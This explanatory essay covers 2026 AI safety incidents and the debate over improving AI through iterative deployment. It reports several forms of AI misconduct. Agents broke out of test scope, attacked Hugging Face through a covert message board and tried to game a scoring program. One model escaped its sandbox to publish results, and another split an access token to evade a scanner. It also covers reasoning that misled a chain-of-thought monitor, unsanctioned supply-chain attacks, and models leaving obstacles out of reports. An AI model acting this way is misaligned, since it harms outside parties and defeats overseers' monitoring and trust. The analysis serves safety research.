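Anthropic also checked which of its newer safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The cyber classifiers released with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads the model's chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning that nothing was real led the monitor to the same conclusion. A failure count based on that monitor would therefore have omitted the worst incident.

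Researchers then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test, with no solution inside the permitted scope, and gave it to newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. All the models faced the same test, but Anthropic designed it around something Mythos 5 had done, which probably makes the other models look safer by comparison, as tests built from flagged conversations do. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

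A test of biased reasoning that Anthropic kept out of training provides better evidence of progress. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on this test, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the rate further. However, Anthropic found no single root cause, and it had no warning from its pre-release checks of misbehaviour this severe. None of those checks had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was simulated or real.

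### A rate that rose between releases

In AISI's tests of OpenAI's models, newer releases more often carried out supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people install, on targets outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.5 completed no such attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI ran the tests in a simulated network and had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity.

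These percentages would match 14, 3 and 0 attacks in 48 runs of each model. If each model was run 48 times, the 95% intervals are 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

The rise could still reflect skill as well as willingness. If both models tried to attack in 40% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, the rates of completed attacks would almost exactly match AISI's figures. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general, such as deceiving developers with fake identities, more often than Sol. That suggests greater willingness, though some of those activities also take skill. Recording attempts and completed attacks separately would help to distinguish skill from willingness.

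Astra behaved better than its predecessors in one respect, because it often asked for permission before attacking and they never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

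AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that the network was fake. AISI concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI reported that in its own alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. A model may comply with ordinary restrictions more often and still do worse in long cyber tasks, so both results can be correct. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

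### Automating the repairs

In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic found that fixing failures can be quick and partly automatic when developers already know how to measure them. Claude, acting as a researcher, tried to reduce ten alignment failures in other models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's rules. It proposed changes to the training, tested the results and tried again.

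The researchers measured success as the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (100% − old score)

On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap to fully honest behaviour, and human researchers' methods closed 20%. If a model originally gave dishonest answers in 40% of cases, Claude's methods would reduce that to 6% and the human researchers' methods to 32%. The measure is a percentage reduction in the failure rate, so it doesn't give the rate that remains.

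Claude improved the scores for all ten failures without making the models less capable. But anyone who tries many methods on one test will tend to choose one that scored well partly by luck. If 100 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the highest-scoring method would look seven or eight points better than it was. The researchers therefore held back some tests while Claude worked. The best methods also worked on these tests, on Petri's invented conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had used.

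That is good evidence that the repairs did more than raise the scores Claude was working towards. The comparison with people is weaker because Claude refined its methods through repeated testing, so some of its advantage may come from the number of attempts rather than better ideas. Developers would need to repeat the tests on any model much larger than those in the study.

The main limit is that researchers chose the ten failures in advance and already had ways to score them. A faster repair process helps only with failures that somebody has noticed. In discussing Astra, AISI called detecting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

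### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for it. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026; Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found during a total of six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

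noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. Earlier, The Decoder had reported that they were trying to steal the solutions. The distinction matters for the repair, because moving the solutions somewhere safer would remove one motive and leave the other.

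OpenAI's technical report shows that in May agents used Artifactory, a shared store for software packages, to communicate in unexpected ways. In early July, they compromised it and caused an outage. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case in which pre-release tests missed some kinds of failure, which staff then saw when using a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and retrained the model before restoring limited access. This usual process of testing and retraining worked well, but it could start only after the failures had happened.

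Testing agents one at a time is a poor way to find coordinated behaviour. For example, if each agent had a 0.1% chance of starting a forbidden message board, and others joined once it existed, a hundred separate tests would have about a 10% chance of producing even one message, and no other agent could reply to it. A group of 1,200 agents would have a 70% chance of starting a board.

A meaningful failure rate for the incident is also hard to calculate. Dividing 700 agents by 1,200 gives 58%, but the agents were influencing one another, so they weren't 1,200 separate trials. By the formula for clustered data, a correlation of 0.5 between agents would make them equivalent to about two independent agents. Counting the incident as a single event instead gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 5.6 such events per comparable period of testing. Neither figure measures the severity of a break-in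 at another company.

About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were faked, so a grader that relied on the transcripts could have miscounted.

For events like this, METR recommends something closer to an accident investigation. Companies would log every incident and examine the most serious ones to find out what drove the agents' behaviour and how training and working conditions produced it. METR argues that independent researchers should ideally do this work, or at least review it. METR is now investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement.

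### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release over such failures. But without a published failure rate, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or what result would have been good enough.

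OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also worse at resisting attempts to get around their rules in early tests. OpenAI adjusted when the models refuse and is looking into the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

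The omissions are worryingly similar to one of the problems that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 may still be better than that model, because OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra instead. Omissions also hide other failures. If an agent meets an obstacle in 20 tasks out of 100 and mentions it in 16, a user who relies on its reports will see a problem rate of 16%. If the next release meets obstacles just as often but mentions them in only 12 tasks, the user will see the rate fall to 12% even though nothing has improved.

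GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes their similar test scores harder to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi argues that as tests become more misleading and the challenge grows, similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. He may be right, but determining that would require evidence beyond these scores, from settings where the model has less reason to suspect a test, such as its ordinary work inside OpenAI.

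OpenAI has meanwhile limited the damage that a misbehaving model can do. Bloomberg reports that the company paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI also improved the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, which monitors models' tasks and can stop them. These limits can prevent another Hugging Face incident even if the models' tendency to misbehave hasn't changed.

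### Safety cases before training

Most of the failures in this section happened before release, so checking a finished model comes too late to prevent them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's concerns to both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it sought "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). For Astra, it introduced a set of alignment tests that a model must pass before more OpenAI staff can use it. In late September it proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training runs continue.

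*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The main claim in a case for a training run might be that the run won't harm anyone outside the company. Narrower claims could support it, such as that the agents can't reach the internet, that monitors will detect an attempt, and that staff can stop the run in time. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

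This kind of argument lets a developer use evidence that a failure rate leaves out, which helps with events too rare or severe to count. But it may rest on an unstated assumption that Butler and Finelli warned about, which is that separate protections fail independently. Suppose agents attempt something harmful in one run in 10,000, and a monitor misses 10% of attempts. If the two failures are independent, one run in 100,000 contains an attempt that the monitor misses. But if half of the attempts come with reasoning that also leads the monitor to approve them, as in the Mythos 5 attack, the monitor misses 55% of attempts, and the rate of missed attempts is 5.5 times as high.

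A model also changes as training continues, so evidence from the start of a run goes out of date. The developer could repeat the tests at regular intervals, but 3,000 attempts with no serious failure only rule out failure rates above about one in 1,000. At that rate, a run with a million tasks would have about 1,000 serious failures. The case therefore has to depend heavily on isolation and monitoring.

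Claims about the isolation of a test environment need testing as much as the model does. Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access. A safety case written at the time could easily have repeated that claim, and somebody would have had to try the connection to discover that it was false.

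## The dispute over relying on gradual improvement for advanced AI

Isolation and safety cases are for harm too severe for a developer to learn about by trial and error. People have long disagreed about how much of AI development will need them. OpenAI and two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect advanced AI to become safe largely as other technologies did, through people using it, finding its failures and correcting them. John Wentworth, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who all write about catastrophic risks from AI, think this process could miss the failures that matter most.

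### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, learns from how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's March 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this approach on the view that AI will advance gradually. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, to arrive in one sudden jump. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the previous one, its failures should be only somewhat worse, and the previous system is a good guide to them.

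Strong evidence shows that using a model reveals failures that laboratories miss. For example, OpenAI's tests did not catch GPT-4o's flattery, but people noticed it within days. In July 2026, after staff found new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI said the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

One of those failures, however, had effects outside the company. The model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat. Instead, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the isolated environment it worked in) and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it. The leak was harmless because the method only helped train small language models in fewer steps, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous method either.

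The claim that small improvements bring only small surprises is weaker, because a modest gain in skill can greatly increase the harm. For example, if an agent must complete all ten steps of an attack, a slightly better success rate at each step can make the whole attack much more likely to succeed.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
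| 90% | 35% |

A developer who counted only completed attacks would see almost none over the first few releases and then a sharp rise. Measuring each step of an attack separately would give much more warning. Gradual improvement therefore helps most when developers test the parts of a dangerous ability before any model can combine them.

OpenAI accepts in its post that insights from earlier models may not carry over to later ones, calling them "useful but not definitive." It says it may one day limit a model to trusted users or release only the tools the model has developed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, acknowledges that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" in releasing them. If earlier releases were safe because the models lacked dangerous capabilities, their record is weak evidence that a more capable model will be safe.

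Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, liked most of the post but accused the company of rewriting history. OpenAI had attributed its reluctance to release GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to its old belief in a sudden jump. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*, Brundage replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually and shared what it learned at each stage, so the caution was part of iterating. An early version of the post, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called such caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. The current version calls it "outsized" and describes it as a source of safety lessons in a world of sudden jumps.

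### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who both worked on the Princeton reliability study, start from how organisations adopt technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Progress is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving software also improves by learning from its own experience, but its development has taken more than two decades because safety limits how far each round of driving can go beyond the last.

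They see this slowness as a protection. They argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less critical work, where a badly designed system would fail, before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

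They compare four developers of self-driving cars as evidence that companies have reason to be careful. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They believe safety caused much of the difference, which is plausible, but four companies are too few to show it.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples are less reassuring. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it could partly rely on a diagnosis the doctor had already made. Use exposed the failure, but only after hospitals had started relying on the tool. They also concede that market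 forces have probably not made social media's recommendation algorithms safe, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to an algorithm than a crash to a car.

The 2026 incidents expose a larger gap in the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Slow adoption can't prevent harm that a system does before it is adopted. They could fairly reply that one of the controls they recommend, giving a system only the access its task requires, might have stopped those agents. But that control limits what a system can do and doesn't depend on anyone having learned from its earlier failures.

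*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a published reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that reliability lags behind capability and that adoption is slow where safety matters. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down how much change AI will bring.

Both arguments for gradual improvement work only if people notice failures, society can recover from them, and they are informative about the next system. GPT-4o's flattery met all three conditions, since OpenAI soon noticed it, reversed it and promised to test for it. Wentworth, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky each argue that failures of more advanced AI may not meet them.

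### Wentworth on problems that iteration misses

Wentworth's argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) can be set out in three lines:

1. If developers can see a problem and keep trying, they can probably fix it, or at least avoid making it worse.
2. If AI causes a catastrophe, the cause will therefore probably be a problem that this process missed.
3. People who want to prevent a catastrophe should therefore work mainly on problems of that kind.

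This argument is about where to direct effort. It could be right even if iteration fixes 99 of every 100 problems, so a long list of successful repairs doesn't refute it.

The step from 2 to 3 is open to question because it leaves out how much the effort would achieve. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, with 8 percentage points from problems that iteration misses and 2 from problems that developers could fix by iterating but might neglect. A project that removed 5% of the first risk would lower the total by 0.4 points, while one that removed half of the second would lower it by 1 point.

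Wentworth also explains why iteration might miss a problem. He imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has a similar effect. It fixes some problems but also favours mistakes that people tend to overlook. This can happen even if the model isn't capable of deliberate deception.

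He called RLHF the only alignment method he knew of that makes problems less visible. Training against an automated detector can also make problems less visible, unless developers check the result with a second detector that they didn't use in training. The executive in his story could have made a similar check by asking customers.

Other problems go unnoticed because nobody asks the right question. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works as promised, so no test records a failure, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Even a warning might not help if people lack the knowledge to check it. Problems can also take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed the harm.

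His last reason, taken from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that trial and error improves what people can measure. A campaigner can test many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but such tests won't show whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. OpenAI had a version of this problem when it could measure users' approval more easily than whether a reply had done them any good.

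One objection is that large organisations hide problems from themselves all the time, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that it survived because extinction was hard to cause with twentieth-century technology. A better objection is that researchers can often extend iteration to problems that seem untestable by finding a way to test them, as Anthropic did with its simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test. But somebody has to suspect a problem before building a test for it.

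### Karnofsky on tests that mislead

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, wishes AI safety were like car safety, where test crashes give a good idea of what happens in real ones and the worst case is usually a handful of accidents and a recall. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), he gives four reasons why a good test result might not mean an AI system is safe.

| Karnofsky's name for the problem | What a good result leaves unknown |
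|---|---|
| Lance Armstrong | Whether the AI behaves well or hides its bad behaviour, as the cyclist hid his doping |
| King Lear | Whether an AI that behaves well under human control would do so once it held the power |
| Lab mice | Whether weaker systems show the behaviour that will matter in stronger ones |
| First contact | Whether any method will still work on AI far more capable than people |

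He argues that a test is good evidence only if the system would behave the same way outside it and later systems resemble the one tested. AI that is capable enough could recognise tests and behave differently during them, and its successors could have abilities that no earlier system had. He concludes that a dangerous system might pass every test, so developers would know little about whether a system that passed was safe. He does not predict that the system they build will be dangerous.

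Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a model's internal workings, which cycling officials couldn't do with Armstrong, and that better AI helps with detection as well as deception. They also want defences outside the model in case detection fails. Karnofsky suggests similar methods, including random audits and studying models' internals. The two sides differ mostly over whether these methods will keep up as AI advances.

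Since 2022, one of his four problems has eased and another has worsened. He wrote that few systems at the time deceived their supervisors in the way he worried about, which made deception hard to study. Researchers now have plenty of examples, as he expected. But evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what outside evaluators can conclude about the newest models.

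The King Lear problem is the hardest to test, because researchers cannot safely give an AI real power over people to see how it behaves. A simulation is the nearest substitute, but its results can mislead. A model might behave well because it suspects a test, or badly because it has correctly worked out that nothing in the simulation is real.

### Yudkowsky on the first critical attempt

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most pessimistic of these arguments in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Its core is roughly this:

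1. Above some level of capability, an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake.
2. Developers can experiment safely only below that level.
3. Systems above it will differ from those below it in ways that break safety methods which had worked until then.
4. The methods therefore have to work on the "first critical try", in conditions where nobody has tested them.

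He accepts that weaker systems can teach developers a good deal. He doubts that what they teach will survive the change.

Replying in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but said Yudkowsky often treats this as if developers can't learn from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot. Aircraft designers also want the first flight with passengers to succeed, and they prepare for it with years of tests in which parts break.

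Suppose a safety method has a 5% chance of ceasing to work at each of ten upgrades. If developers notice and repair every break before the next upgrade, only a break at the last upgrade can remain unrepaired, and the risk of that is 5%. If they can't see the breaks, the chance that the method has stopped working by the end is about 40%. Christiano's position is closer to the first case. Yudkowsky would add that the last upgrade is unlike the others, so its risk could be far above 5% even if developers had repaired every earlier break.

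Narayanan and Kapoor reject premise 1 instead. They accept that capabilities may keep rising indefinitely, but argue that people can stop capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero. This uncertainty is a reason to do more research, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

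Counting failures can't settle the dispute, because an event that can happen only once has no failure rate. Even if the next system were exactly like the last, Littlewood and Strigini's result shows that a period without failures would give only limited confidence about a longer period to come.

### Leveson on reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability and safety are different properties. A component is reliable if it meets its requirements, while safety depends on how all the components, and the people who run them, work together. An accident can happen when no component has failed, so this problem would remain even if developers noticed every failure.

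Her examples include NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Investigators think that when the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced a brief signal, as engineers knew they would. The software, following its requirements, treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications, so a count of component failures would have been zero.

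Making a component more reliable can make the whole system less safe. OpenAI's earlier models gave up on publishing their results when a sandbox blocked them, but its newer, long-running model kept trying until it escaped the same sandbox and published its results. Measured by how often models finish their tasks, this would have counted as an improvement. In another case, a security scanner blocked the newer model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them later, so the scanner never detected the whole token. OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor the entire sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable alone.

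A programme that only counts failures therefore also needs a method like Leveson's. Engineers using it start from the losses that people want to prevent, such as a break-in at another company, and work out which combinations of actions could lead to one. They then set limits on the whole system and check that each limit holds. For an AI agent, they would ask who can grant it network access, what happens if a monitor and the agent make the same mistake, and who has the authority to stop a test overnight.

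This approach appeals to people on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several of its tools, such as circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies a related idea to the Hugging Face incident. "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for an accident that grows out of the interactions in a complex, tightly connected system. But the analysis depends on someone imagining the dangerous combination in advance, so it is open to Wentworth's objection about the generator.

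### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides disagree on four questions, and each has observations that would favour one answer or the other.

| Question | Would support relying on iteration | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do small failures resemble large ones? | Serious incidents have causes that appeared earlier in minor ones | A serious incident has a cause that no earlier record contains |
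| Will developers notice failures? | Auditors find nearly all the failures that others have deliberately planted | Scores improve on the tests used in training but not on hidden ones |
| Will there be time to correct them? | Repairs are complete before a more capable model arrives | New models arrive while developers are still investigating the old one |
| Do lessons carry over to new models? | Repairs keep working on larger models without further changes | Old failures return, or worse ones appear, after an upgrade |

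The Hugging Face incident is evidence both for and against relying on iteration. There were smaller failures to learn from in the weeks before, but OpenAI didn't act on them in time. That was partly a failure of people and procedures, which OpenAI can correct more easily than a model that hides its intentions.

Time may become the most important of the four. Karnofsky worried in 2022 that by the time researchers could study deceptive AI directly, companies might already be using it to build better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It says AI that designs its own successor is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Faster work could also speed up repairs, so the amount of code doesn't show whether AI development or repair is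 speeding up more. Developers can also gain time by pausing, as OpenAI did in 2026, though competitors may not pause.

The evidence is mixed on whether lessons carry over to later models. Claude's fixes for alignment failures also worked on larger models, but GPT-6 Astra completed forbidden supply-chain attacks far more often than its predecessor. Neither result involves a jump as large as the one Yudkowsky has in mind, and testing a jump that large would carry the same risk the test was meant to measure.

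### Whether anyone has changed their mind

Karnofsky revised part of his view in a late 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Safety work used to offer little feedback, but he thinks this has "reversed completely", according to a summary by the interviewer, Robert Wiblin. He still told Wiblin that, although he is happy for society to solve the problems of most technologies as they come along, for AI this is "a really, really bad way to handle this technology".

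Narayanan has made his position more explicitly conditional. The 2025 essay rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly takes off. Narayanan (2026), in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the framework is right "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it", because he expects the obstacles outside the laboratory to remain. He gave the lecture before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The Princeton study found that reliability rose slowly, which fits his prediction of slow adoption, provided that companies do wait for systems to become reliable.

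*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, again argues that methods tested on AI too weak to take over may fail on the first AI that can.

OpenAI still defends iterative deployment, but its practice is now somewhat closer to what critics of that approach want. It has held back its largest training run and proposed safety cases, neither of which it would have needed to do if it relied only on learning from releases.
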